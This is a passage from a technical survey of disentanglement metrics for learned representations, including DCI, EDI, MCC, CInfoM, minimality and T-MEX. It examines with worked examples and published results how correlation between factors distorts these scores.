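| Model | D, lasso | D, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
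| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The VAE is a β-VAE with the ordinary penalty, and InfoGAN is an image generator trained so that the units it started from can be recovered from its output. InfoGAN had the lowest error when lasso was the predictor, but it had a higher error than both VAEs when the predictor was the forest, which could use the non-linear relations in the VAEs' codes.

Before interpreting D, it is worth checking that the prediction error is low. Carbonneau and colleagues tested eight factors against eight units of pure noise and found that lasso gave scores above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. The penalty left a few random weights nonzero, and these look like isolated links between units and factors.

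Tree depth can bias the scores in either direction. Hsu and colleagues found that D and C are highly sensitive to depth and easy to overestimate if the tester does not tune it for prediction accuracy. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that a forest that overfits will underestimate both. Both errors can occur because very shallow trees can use only the strongest units, while very deep trees keep splitting on noise. Eastwood and Williams chose the depth with the lowest error on separate validation images, but Hsu and colleagues note that some later work skipped this step.

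Even so, Carbonneau and colleagues judged forest-based DCI the best all-round metric they reviewed. It handles non-linear relations, doesn't require sorting values into bins, and distinguishes a factor spread over two units from one spread over four, which MIG can't do. It was also by far the slowest. They drew the factors independently in all their experiments, so their verdict doesn't extend to correlated factors.

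Hsu and colleagues computed both InfoMEC and forest-based DCI for the same trained models. The rankings agreed fairly well for modularity (a rank correlation of 0.80) and less well for compactness (0.59), but the values can be far apart:

| Model | Shapes3D, InfoM | Shapes3D, D | Falcor3D, InfoM | Falcor3D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
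| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

On Falcor3D, the β-VAE and QLAE tie on InfoM, but QLAE scores much higher on D. A reported "modularity of 0.7" therefore means little without the name of the score and, for DCI, the predictor and its settings.

### DCI-ES: explicitness and size

In 2023 Eastwood and six co-authors extended the framework under the name DCI-ES and demonstrated it on MPI3D and Cars3D, a set of car images. They argued that two codes may allow equally good predictions even though one needs a much more powerful predictor. To measure this difference, they train predictors of increasing capacity, such as wider networks or larger forests, and plot error against capacity. **Explicitness** (E) comes from the area under this curve. It is 1 if the simplest predictor reaches the lowest error, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line as capacity grows. **Size** (S) is the number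 of factors divided by the number of units, so the teapot codes, with ten units for five factors, have a size of 0.5.

InfoE gives 0.5 both to the code with one copied coin and one "coins differ" unit and to a code that lacks s2, but the curve can distinguish them. With trees of increasing depth, the error for s2 in the first code would be high at depth one and zero at depth two, whereas in the second code it would never drop. The result still depends on the family of predictors, because a linear model with an added product term could predict s2 from the first code immediately.

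DCI-ES also links the original scores to **identifiability**, the question of when a method is sure to recover the true factors. If a code has as many units as factors, a linear predictor makes no errors, and D and C are both 1, then each factor must equal a single unit times a constant. This holds even when the factors are correlated, as long as no factor is an exact linear function of the others. But it requires zero error, and D can fall quickly when there is noise, as in the example above.

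Finally, the extension lets testers compute D and C for any predictor, including one whose inner workings are hidden. They then need to measure importance without looking inside the predictor, for instance by shuffling one unit's values across the data and measuring the loss of accuracy. Correlated inputs may also be a problem here. *Understanding Random Forests* cites a 2008 finding that shuffling overestimates their importance, although a later experiment did not confirm it.

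### EDI: a return to mutual information

Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, proposed the Exclusivity Disentanglement Index, or EDI, to avoid DCI's dependence on a predictor. They replace importance with the share of the code's information about a factor that one unit holds:

Rᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ; sⱼ) / I(z₁, …, zₘ; sⱼ)

A unit's exclusivity is its largest share minus the root mean square of its other shares. To score modularity, EDI assigns each unit to its main factor, adds up the exclusivities for each factor, caps each sum at 1 and averages over the factors. A small neural network estimates the mutual information, so EDI doesn't need bins.

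Julka and colleagues tested the scores on constructed codes with 50,000 samples each. For a code with both factors in one unit, EDI's modularity was 0.43, against 0.57 for DCI and 0.75 for the modularity score. For a modular code that spread a factor over two units, EDI's compactness was 0.57 and DCI's was 0.68. They built these codes to lack the property being scored, so they count lower values as better. As the relation between factors and units became more non-linear, EDI stayed at 1 while DCI declined. They link the decline to lasso, so it is not evidence against DCI computed with a random forest.

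However, EDI loses DCI's main advantage because the numerator of Rᵢⱼ is again the information in one unit alone, even though the denominator uses all the units. For the ideal encoder at 90% agreement, each unit has shares of 1 and 0.531, and EDI is 0.47. The tests could not reveal this because they also drew all factors independently.

Another problem with adding up exclusivities is that mixed units don't lower the score. If units 1 and 2 each copy a different one of two independent coins and unit 3 carries both equally, unit 3 has an exclusivity of zero and subtracts nothing from the sums, so EDI is 1. It would still be 1 with a hundred more units like unit 3. EDI's modularity thus measures whether each factor has pure units somewhere in the code, regardless of how many mixed units there are.

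## What correlated factors do to the scores

Correlation between factors can lower an encoder's score even when the encoder stays exactly the same. In the running example, unit z1 copies s1, unit z2 copies s2, and the two factors agree 90% of the time. Each factor has 1 bit of entropy, so the normalised mutual information is:

| | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| s2 | 0.531 | 1 |

With independent factors, the two smaller entries would be 0 and every score would be 1. At 90% agreement:

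- **MIG:** the gap for each factor is 1 − 0.531, so MIG is 0.47.
- **Modularity score:** each unit deviates from its template by 0.531² / 1² = 0.282, so the score is 0.72.
- **InfoM:** each unit's main factor has a share of 1 / 1.531 = 0.653, and rescaling gives (0.653 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.31. InfoC is also 0.31 because the table is symmetric.

The same calculation for other levels of agreement shows how differently the scores react.

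| Agreement | I(s1;s2) | MIG | Modularity score | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The modularity score changes little when the correlation is weak, because it squares each unit's information about factors other than its main one. When the factors agree 99% of the time, all three scores are close to those of a thoroughly mixed code.

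DCI does not fall this way if its predictor always finds the better unit. D is then 1 at any agreement below 100%, whereas it was only 0.17 for the same encoder with the fully random forest described earlier.

How far the scores fall also depends on how many factors are correlated. Suppose there are six factors, as in Shapes3D, and the encoder copies each into its own unit. If only one pair of factors agrees 90% of the time and the rest are independent, MIG is 0.82, InfoM is 0.86 and the modularity score is 0.98. If every pair agrees 90% of the time, MIG is 0.47 and the modularity score is 0.72, the same as with two factors, but InfoM drops to 0.13 because each unit now shares information with five other factors.

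### Training data and evaluation data

A network trained and evaluated on the same correlated dataset can score badly for two reasons. Training on correlated factors may have made its units more mixed. Or the units may be no more mixed than they would be after training on uncorrelated data, and the score is low only because the factors are correlated in the evaluation data, as in the calculation above. A single score isn't enough to tell which reason applies.

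Correlation between factors can affect the scores through the evaluation data or through what the network learns in training. An experimenter can measure the first effect by fixing the encoder and varying the correlation in the evaluation data, and the second by training networks on data with different correlations and evaluating them all on the same independent factors.

### Fixed encoders and rising correlation

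Joshi and colleagues took the first approach, using constructed encoders instead of trained ones. They drew factors from a Gaussian distribution in which each factor has variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation ρ. They then computed the units by formula, usually for 1,000 samples, and averaged the scores over five random seeds. Because nothing is trained, a change in the score can't come from a change in the network.

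The comparison used two encoders. The perfect encoder multiplies each factor by a positive constant. The mixed encoder multiplies the list of factors by an invertible matrix, so each unit is a weighted sum of the factors. The mixed code preserves all the information, but its units are not modular.

Their main subject is the **mean correlation coefficient**, or MCC. Of the 62 papers they found on causal representation learning and a related field, nonlinear independent component analysis, 25 used MCC and only two used DCI. To compute it:

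1. Take the absolute correlation between every factor and every unit.
2. Match each factor to a different unit so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
3. Average the correlations of the matched pairs.

The perfect encoder gets an MCC of 1 at every ρ. The trouble is with the mixed encoder. In a two-factor version of their derivation, the units are

z1 = s1 + εs2,  z2 = εs1 + s2

where ε, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of mixing. The best match pairs z1 with s1 and z2 with s2, and both pairs have the correlation

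MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.94 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, s2 becomes nearly a copy of s1, so adding some of s2 to a unit barely changes its values. The unit still depends on both factors, but hardly any samples in the data show it. Strong negative correlation has the same effect, since s2 is then nearly a copy of −s1. MCC is lowest at ρ = −ε, which is −0.5 here.

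MCC can be high even when the code has only half the dimensions it needs. If both units equal s1 + s2, the two factors can't be recovered separately, yet MCC is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. In the experiments, the mixed encoder's MCC reached 0.97, and the problem worsened with more factors.

When factors are strongly correlated, MCC can be nearly perfect for a mixed code, whereas MIG can be very low even for a perfect one. With five or more factors, the perfect encoder's MIG fell from about 0.8 at ρ = 0 to about 0.2 at ρ = 0.99, much as the yes/no example would suggest.

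DCI separated the two encoders better, but its disentanglement score (D) for the mixed one was close to zero even when the mixing was moderate. InfoM showed the same pattern for the mixed encoder, with even lower values. Joshi and colleagues count DCI's near-zero scores as false negatives, because a linear map can still recover all the factors. That objection is fair if the aim is to test for linear recovery, but a low modularity score is correct when each unit depends on every factor. D alone can't distinguish this code from noise, which is another reason to check the prediction error.

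For correlated factors, their checklist recommends the R² of a regression that predicts the factors from all the units. This measures explicitness, and both encoders get about 1, so it doesn't show whether single units are modular. Correlation can also inflate R². When an encoder left out some of ten factors, R² was higher than the share of factors it kept, because the regression could partly predict the missing factors from those that remained. Similarly, in the running example, a code that contains s1 and omits s2 has an InfoE of 0.5 if the factors are independent, but 0.77 if they agree 90% of the time.

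These encoders have no noise, which makes DCI look more robust to correlated factors than it would with noisy units. The units of a trained network are usually noisy, and when factors are correlated, even a little noise can lower D sharply, as in the earlier calculation.

### Networks trained on correlated data

The second approach is to test whether training on correlated factors makes the units mix factors more. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of this question, with 4,260 trained models.

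A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to generate images from random units, which are usually drawn independently of one another (a factorised prior). Träuble and colleagues began by proving that if the true factors are dependent, a VAE with this prior can match the data distribution exactly only if its units mix the factors. The proof covers continuous factors that a smooth, invertible map can turn into independent units.

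Suppose a generator has one unit for each of the two yes/no factors and draws both as independent fair coins. It produces each mismatched combination a quarter of the time, although each makes up only 5% of the data. Its average log-likelihood falls short of the optimum by 0.531 bits per example, which is the mutual information between the factors. Suppose instead that unit 1 copies s1 and unit 2 is on when the factors differ. Unit 2 is then on 10% of the time whatever the value of s1, so the units are independent and a generator that draws them separately can reproduce the data perfectly. The mixed code therefore fits the data better than the modular one.

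MIG is also higher for the mixed code. Unit 1 has 1 bit of mutual information with s1 and 0.531 bits with s2, and unit 2 has none with either factor alone, so the gaps are 1 for s1 and 0.531 for s2. The table gives MIG and the disentanglement score D for both codes. The predictor for D is a tree that always chooses the best split. Importance is the reduction in entropy, shared equally where two orders of splitting are equally good.

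| Code | MIG, independent | MIG, 90% agreement | D, independent | D, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per factor | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| s1 and "factors differ" | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The mixed code gets the higher MIG score once agreement exceeds about 83%, so anyone who used MIG to choose between these codes on such data would pick the wrong one.

Träuble and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and five random seeds, on three image datasets. In each dataset they correlated one pair of factors and drew the others independently. The probability of a pair of values for the correlated factors was proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them on a common scale, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the most distant pair is about a third as likely as a pair of equal values at σ = 0.7, but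 roughly 270,000 times less likely at σ = 0.2.

One measure of mixing between two factors links a unit to a factor when a tree-based predictor gives the unit enough importance for that factor. The measure is the highest importance threshold at which shared units still connect the two factors. A higher value means more mixing.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
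| Shapes3D, object size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

For the other pairs, the median stayed within 0.01 of its starting value in all three datasets. The effect is large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two, where much of the mixing is present even without correlation.

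Träuble and colleagues also changed one unit at a time and decoded the results. In models trained on Shapes3D with size and azimuth strongly correlated, two units typically each changed both factors, one along the main line of the correlation and the other across it. This is the 45-degree rotation described earlier, which turns two correlated Gaussian factors of equal variance into independent units. The decoded images are better evidence than the scores that the networks mixed the factors, because the images don't depend on the distribution used to compute a score.

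Yet the standard scores mostly failed to detect this mixing. MIG, DCI and several others, computed over all factors, showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether or not the evaluation data were correlated. Träuble and colleagues attributed this partly to averaging over many factors, most of which were uncorrelated. When they computed the scores for the two correlated factors alone, DCI tracked the mixing, but the others showed only weak trends or none. The table of the two codes suggests that MIG might fail even then partly because mixing can raise it on correlated data.

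### Correlation does not always lead to mixing

Correlation in the training data tends to make a VAE's units mix factors, but other information can counteract this. Träuble and colleagues also trained models on pairs of images that differed in just one factor, without labelling which one. These models often reached a perfect DCI score at every strength of correlation, even though the pairs followed the correlation in the data. After training, a linear regression on the two mixed units, fitted with 100 labelled images, cut the entanglement of size and azimuth from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, so the units still held much of the information needed to separate the factors.

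Dorrell and colleagues reached a related conclusion in theory. In their model of efficient, brain-like codes, the best code is modular if all combinations of extreme values occur for every pair of factors, however strongly the factors are correlated. A VAE with a factorised prior behaves differently because its training objective directly rewards independence.

Roth and colleagues built this distinction into a training method that rewards units whose values occur in all combinations, rather than units that are independent. For each pair of units, they take the values in a batch of images, form every possible combination, and measure the distance from the most isolated combination to the nearest real one. Minimising this distance discourages missing combinations but still allows the units to be correlated. Across more than 20,000 models and up to 14 kinds of correlation, the method raised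 DCI disentanglement by as much as 61% relative to standard VAEs.

A newer method appears to be even more robust, though the evidence is limited. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombining parts of its codes gives valid images, and does not require the parts to be independent. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs at σ = 0.1. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds, which was 0.11 for independent factors. But this score again covers all factors, and scores of that kind did not reveal mixing in Träuble and colleagues' models.

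Labels for every factor do not guarantee modular units either. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two factors and a noisy measurement of each. When the factors have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction of the first factor, s1, is 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other. The second measurement helps because it partly cancels the noise in the first. The resulting unit is therefore mixed, and the predictions explain 91.9% of the variance on data with the same correlation as the training data, but 87.6% when the factors are independent.

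Forcing the two units to be independent gave worse results, with weights of 1.07 and −0.46 and only 69.8% of the variance explained even on the correlated data. Funke and colleagues instead required the units to be independent once one of the factors is known. This gave weights of 1 and 0, and the predictions explained 90.9% of the variance in both cases.

In language models, Mueller and colleagues found that the effect of correlation depends heavily on the method. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and oversampled certain combinations, such as positive sentences about science. They then trained two kinds of tool to read the internal activity of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, leaving the models themselves unchanged. A **probe** is a simple classifier for one concept. A **sparse autoencoder** rewrites the activity as a longer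 list of units, few of which are active at once.

Their version of MCC matches each concept to its best unit, and two concepts can share a unit. Probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9, though their scores began to fall above 0.5. One type of sparse autoencoder kept a steady score even under complete correlation. It learns from the differences between pairs of inputs in which concepts change, similar to the image pairs that helped Träuble and colleagues' models. DCI disentanglement remained high for all the sparse autoencoders, but it averages over all four concepts, so it could stay high even if the two correlated concepts were partly mixed.

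### Scoring on decorrelated data

Funke and colleagues propose training on correlated data but computing the scores on data in which the factors are independent. In the running example, this raises the perfect encoder's MIG from 0.47 to 1 and lowers the mixed code's from 0.77 to 0.50, so the perfect encoder correctly scores higher. When they scored models of face photographs and artificial data this way, training with the conditional requirement gave better results across a wide range of metrics than training with labels alone or with forced independence.

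The same idea works without a disentanglement score. If a model has separated two factors, its accuracy on one should not depend on the value of the other, so Funke and colleagues compare accuracy before and after a change in the correlation. They selected celebrity photographs from CelebA so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. An ordinary classifier then failed to recognise 49% of the non-smiling men. Adding their conditional requirement reduced this to 25%. Unlike a single score, the test also shows which groups have more errors when the model mixes the factors.

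*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) follows Funke and colleagues in training on correlated images and testing on uncorrelated ones. Methods that simply forced independence had low mutual information but high prediction error, because they had discarded useful information. Methods without that constraint predicted better but kept more redundant information. These faults would be harder to tell apart on correlated test data, where a model can guess a lost factor from another one.

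Even on uncorrelated data, Träuble and colleagues' scores over all factors showed no trend, so a tester should also score the suspect factors separately.

The main drawback is having to obtain the recombined data. This is easy with a renderer, because the experimenter can set each factor independently. With a fixed collection, the tester must label the factors and then select or reweight examples. Suppose 10,000 labelled examples have two yes/no factors that agree 90% of the time. Each mismatched combination has about 500 examples, so a balanced selection has about 2,000. At 99% agreement, a balanced selection has only about 200. With more factors, the rarest combinations soon have no examples, and selecting or reweighting can't supply a combination that never occurs.

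A decorrelated score also depends on how the network encodes inputs that were rare or absent in training. Träuble and colleagues found that their most disentangled model of strongly correlated Shapes3D images could reconstruct combinations of size and azimuth that had effectively zero probability in training, and that it encoded them where the pattern of familiar combinations would predict. Models with correlated object colours behaved similarly. But these were simple rendered scenes, and a network trained on photographs or text may encode unfamiliar combinations less regularly. Its score would then reflect that irregularity as well as any mixing of factors on ordinary inputs.

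## Scores that allow for dependence between factors

A tester who cannot get data with independent factors can use a score that allows for the dependence. CInfoM and T-MEX condition on the other factors, which removes the information that a unit encoding only one factor carries about factors correlated with it. Minimality keeps this information from affecting the score by never comparing a unit's information about one factor with its information about another.

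### CInfoM

Dorrell and colleagues needed to compare networks trained on factors with different kinds of dependence, so they adapted InfoM. In their version, CInfoM (conditional InfoM), each entry of the table is the information a unit carries about a factor for someone who already knows all the other factors. Write s for the full list of n factors and s₋ᵢ for the list without factor i. The calculation has four steps:

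1. Compute the conditional information as a difference: I(z; sᵢ | s₋ᵢ) = I(z; s) − I(z; s₋ᵢ).
2. Divide it by H(sᵢ | s₋ᵢ), the uncertainty about factor i that the other factors leave. The result, C, lies between 0 and 1.
3. For each unit, divide the largest C by the sum of its C values.
4. Average these shares over the units and rescale as for InfoM: (average share − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

The table applies this to three possible units when two yes/no factors agree 90% of the time. The normaliser is 0.469 bits for both factors.

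| Unit | I(z; s1, s2) | I(z; s1) | I(z; s2) | C for s1 | C for s2 | CInfoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of s1 | 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Factors differ" (XOR) | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both factors (four values) | 1.469 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the unit that copies s1, conditioning removes the 0.531 bits about s2. Only 0.469 bits of the unit's information about s1 remain, but this equals the uncertainty about s1 that remains once s2 is known, so C is 1. The perfect encoder has one such unit for each factor, so it scores 1, compared with 0.31 under InfoM.

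Given one factor, the XOR unit, whose share in InfoM was 0/0, determines the other, so both C values are 1 and the unit scores 0. All three results are the same at any level of agreement strictly between 0% and 100%.

In the code that pairs a copy of s1 with an XOR unit, CInfoM scores the copy 1 and the XOR unit 0, correctly giving the XOR unit the low score, which DCI does not. The overall CInfoM is therefore 0.5 whether or not the factors are correlated, whereas MIG rises with the correlation.

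Noise does not affect a pure unit's CInfoM score either. A unit that copies s1 with occasional random errors still gives no information about s2 once s1 is known, so it scores 1. This is an advantage over DCI, whose score for correlated factors can drop sharply when the units are slightly noisy. But a high CInfoM score therefore does not show that the units encode their factors accurately, so a tester needs to report explicitness as well.

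Some of the networks in Dorrell and colleagues' experiments had to report the factors through a linear readout, which cannot use information stored in a non-linear form. For these they replaced mutual information with V-information for linear predictors, using the same difference:

I_V(z → sᵢ | s₋ᵢ) = I_V(z → s) − I_V(z → s₋ᵢ)

The normaliser becomes H_V(sᵢ | s₋ᵢ). This version needs a predictor that treats the factors jointly. If the predictor handles each factor separately and adds up the errors, the terms for the other factors cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the ordinary pairwise information about factor i. The score then falls as correlation increases, as before.

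### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega began from four properties that they want a unit z to have if it is meant to represent a factor s:

- **Factors-invariance:** for someone who knows s, z carries no information about the other factors. This corresponds to modularity.
- **Nuisances-invariance:** for someone who knows s, z carries no information about nuisances, meaning properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task, such as the shadow in a photograph of fruit.
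- **Representations-invariance:** for someone who knows z, the other units add nothing about s. This corresponds to compactness.
- **Explicitness:** for someone who knows all the units, the input adds nothing about s. Unlike Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness, this does not require the information to be easy to read.

They then reduce the four properties to two. A unit is **minimal** for s if all its information about the input x is information about s. It is **sufficient** for s if it has all the information about s that the input contains. The scores measure how close a unit comes to each ideal:

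minimality = I(z; s) / I(z; x)

sufficiency = I(z; s) / I(s; x)

If the input determines both the unit and the factor, the denominators are the entropies H(z) and H(s). Almudévar and Ortega score the minimality of a whole code by taking each unit's highest minimality over the factors and averaging over units. For sufficiency, they take each factor's highest sufficiency over the units and average over factors.

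Almudévar and Ortega prove that a unit is sufficient for a factor exactly when it has representations-invariance and the code is explicit for that factor. They also prove that a minimal unit has both factors-invariance and nuisances-invariance, but a unit with both need not be minimal. For example, suppose s1, s2 and an irrelevant coin flip are independent fair bits, and a unit stores s1 along with a second bit that is on when s2 and the coin differ. Given s1, the unit reveals nothing about s2 alone or the coin alone, so it has both invariances. Yet half its information is unrelated to s1, so its minimality is 0.5. They cite such joint effects as a reason to measure minimality directly. A more practical reason is that measuring minimality doesn't require labels for nuisances, which datasets seldom have.

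Both scores use the same pairwise information as MIG and InfoM, without conditioning. A copy of s1 has a minimality of 1 at any correlation because the formula does not include the copy's information about s2.

Sufficiency is the normalised information that the best unit for each factor carries about that factor, so it measures compactness only in the sense that one unit is enough. Five units that each copy the same factor give a sufficiency of 1 and a mutual information gap of 0. A single unit that stores every factor also gives a sufficiency of 1, so the score is of little use without minimality.

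To estimate the scores, Almudévar and Ortega sort the values of continuous units into bins. The choice of bins can affect minimality. If a unit perfectly copies a factor spread evenly over a range, and the tester sorts the unit into 20 bins but the factor into five, the unit's entropy is 4.32 bits and its information about the factor is at most 2.32 bits. Minimality is therefore at most 0.54, even though the copy is perfect.

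### Tests on constructed codes and trained networks

Almudévar and Ortega first tested the scores on codes they constructed themselves, with four factors of five values each. They drew four independent random numbers between 0 and 1, one per factor, and computed each factor as a weighted average of all four, with weight δ on its own number and the rest shared equally among the other three. They then sorted the averages into five classes. The factors are independent at δ = 1 and become more dependent as δ falls to 1/4.

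The units mix the factors in the same way. Unit j is the cosine of a weighted average of the four factors, with weight α on factor j, so α = 1 gives a perfect encoder and α = 1/4 mixes all four equally. The cosine makes the relation non-linear without losing information. Almudévar and Ortega could then check their two requirements, that a perfect encoder scores 1 however dependent the factors are, and that a mixed encoder's score rises as the factors become more dependent.

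With 5,000 samples and 20 bins, only minimality and sufficiency met both requirements. MIG and the modularity score never reached 1 when the dependence was strongest. DCI's disentanglement and completeness hardly changed with δ. Almudévar and Ortega count this as a failure of the second requirement, but someone who thinks a score should ignore correlation would count it as a success.

In the extreme case, δ = 1/4, all four factors are the same average of the same four numbers. They are therefore identical, and a mixture of them equals any one of them. Every encoder is perfect at this setting, so a score of 1 doesn't show how a metric treats mixing.

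A further test used independent factors and added a random nuisance to each unit. Minimality was the only score that fell as the nuisance grew. Sufficiency stayed constant, as the theory predicts, because the nuisance was small enough that the factor could still be recovered. CInfoM was not in the comparison, but its formula implies that it would not have changed either. If a unit stores s1 and a coin flip that is not among the listed factors, CInfoM is 1 and minimality is 0.5. This difference matters to someone who plans to delete the unit, because the network might need the unlisted content. However, a low minimality score does not indicate whether that content is useful or just noise.

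Almudévar and Ortega then trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets (dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D), combining six network architectures with six training methods. After training, they introduced dependence between the factors without changing the encoders, either by correlating one, two or three pairs of factors or by making one factor depend on all the others. For each setting, they ranked the encoders by every score and compared the rankings with the encoders' performance on two tasks.

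One task was to predict each factor from a single unit, using a random forest and only 1,000 samples. With independent factors, sufficiency had the highest rank correlation with accuracy, and most other scores also did reasonably well. As dependence increased, sufficiency kept its correlation while the others lost much of theirs. This result supports sufficiency less than it seems to, because sufficiency is the information about a factor in its best single unit and so ought to track how well a single unit predicts that factor.

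The other comparison was with the interventional robustness score, which measures how little a unit changes when factors other than its own change. Minimality had a positive rank correlation with this score on all three datasets and at every level of dependence. Most other scores had weak or negative correlations with it, and some switched sign as the dependence changed. This evidence is better because interventional robustness is not just minimality in another form. But the comparison included only older scores besides minimality, so it does not show that minimality tracks robustness better than CInfoM or T-MEX does.

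### Should a score rise with correlation?

Almudévar and Ortega's second requirement conflicts with Joshi and colleagues' view that a score should depend only on the encoder. A unit that stores both yes/no factors shows the difference. When the factors are independent, the unit has 2 bits of entropy and 1 bit of information about each factor, so its minimality is 1/2 = 0.50. At 90% agreement, its entropy falls to 1.469 bits and its minimality rises to 1/1.469 = 0.68. At 99% agreement, its minimality is 0.93. CInfoM is 0 in all three cases. The table includes other units.

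| Unit | Minimality, independent | Minimality, 90% agreement | CInfoM, independent | CInfoM, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of s1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both factors | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 in a random 80% of samples, otherwise s2 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Sum, s1 + s2 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference, s1 − s2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Minimality can fall as dependence rises. A unit that encodes the difference between the factors becomes less informative about either of them as they agree more often, and its minimality falls by almost half. Almudévar and Ortega's constructed codes could not show this because they only averaged factors that were positively correlated. This matters in practice because VAEs trained on correlated factors tend to learn units close to a sum and a difference of those factors.

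CInfoM does not fully meet Joshi and colleagues' requirement either. It is constant for pure units and for units that mix the two factors equally, but it falls from 0.70 to 0.65 for the partly mixed unit in the table. Joshi and colleagues did not test CInfoM, and of the six scores they rated, only R², which does not measure modularity, fully met the requirement.

When the factors agree in 90% of samples, the partly mixed unit matches s1 in 98% of them. It can therefore stand in for s1 on similar data with little error, and a minimality of 0.86 describes it fairly. But the high minimality does not reflect how much the match depends on the correlation between the factors. The unit matches s1 in only 90% of samples when the factors are independent, and would match it in 80% if they always disagreed.

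Minimality on correlated data thus suits a user who will apply the units to data with the same correlation. CInfoM is better for comparing encoders across datasets, predicting behaviour after the correlation changes, or deciding whether a unit encodes only one factor. Deleting a unit that encodes two highly correlated factors removes both, even if they rarely vary separately in the data.

### T-MEX: counting the wrong dependencies

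Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, replaced the amount of conditional information with a yes/no test. They work on causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables that influence one another, so independence between factors is not even an approximation there. Their score is called T-MEX, for test-based measurement exclusivity, and takes three steps to compute:

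1. Write down the expected pattern, a table with a 1 where a unit should depend on a factor and a 0 everywhere else. For a modular code with one unit per factor, each row and each column has a single 1.
2. For every unit and factor, run a statistical test of the hypothesis that the unit is independent of that factor given all the other factors. Enter 1 if the test rejects the hypothesis and 0 if it does not.
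3. Count the entries in which the two tables differ.

The best score is 0. A positive count includes both unwanted dependencies and missing ones.

Even a perfect encoder can get a positive score by chance. Let α be the significance level, the highest probability that a test reports a dependence where none exists. Let β be the power, the lowest probability that it detects a real one. If the encoder matches the expected pattern and each test uses its own samples, then

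expected T-MEX ≤ α × (number of 0s) + (1 − β) × (number of 1s)

With five factors, five units, a 5% significance level and perfect power, the limit is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A score of 1 is therefore normal for a flawless code of this size, but could be serious for a code with one unit. When many tests use the same samples, Yao and colleagues recommend a correction such as Bonferroni–Holm, which limits the probability of any false alarms.

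They tested the score in a simulation with five variables that influenced one another linearly. They wanted to estimate the effect of variable 4 on variable 5, and could observe only those two. Variable 1 influenced both and would bias the estimate unless they adjusted for it, so a network had to learn a unit that measured only variable 1.

Model A was fully trained for 50,001 steps, and model B was trained for only 51. Model C was a copy of A, deliberately spoiled by adding 0.2 times variable 2 to its unit and subtracting 0.1 times variable 3. The table gives averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples, including R² for predicting each hidden variable from the unit.

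| Model | T-MEX | R², variable 1 | R², variable 2 | R², variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained) | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B (barely trained) | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C (spoiled) | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

R² is misleading here. Model A's unit doesn't encode variables 2 and 3, but it predicts them well because they are correlated with variable 1. Model C's unit encodes both but predicts them less well, so a tester looking for low R² on the unwanted variables would judge C purer. T-MEX ranks the models correctly, and A's score of 0.12 is close to the 0.10 expected by chance from two tests at the 5% level. The error in the estimated effect of variable 4 on variable 5 also followed T-MEX closely, but showed no clear relation to R².

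A limitation of T-MEX is that it counts detectable dependencies without measuring their strength. Model C's unit contains only small amounts of variables 2 and 3, yet it has both possible unwanted dependencies and gets the same two points as a unit that mixed all three variables equally. The count also depends on sample size, since a test can detect smaller traces of another factor with more samples and can miss heavy mixing with too few. CInfoM is better for judging how mixed a unit is, and T-MEX for judging whether there is good evidence that it is mixed at all.

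The result also depends on the choice of test. In the simulation, Yao and colleagues used a test based on linear regression, which suited their linear variables. Linear regression would not detect how an XOR unit depends on its factors.

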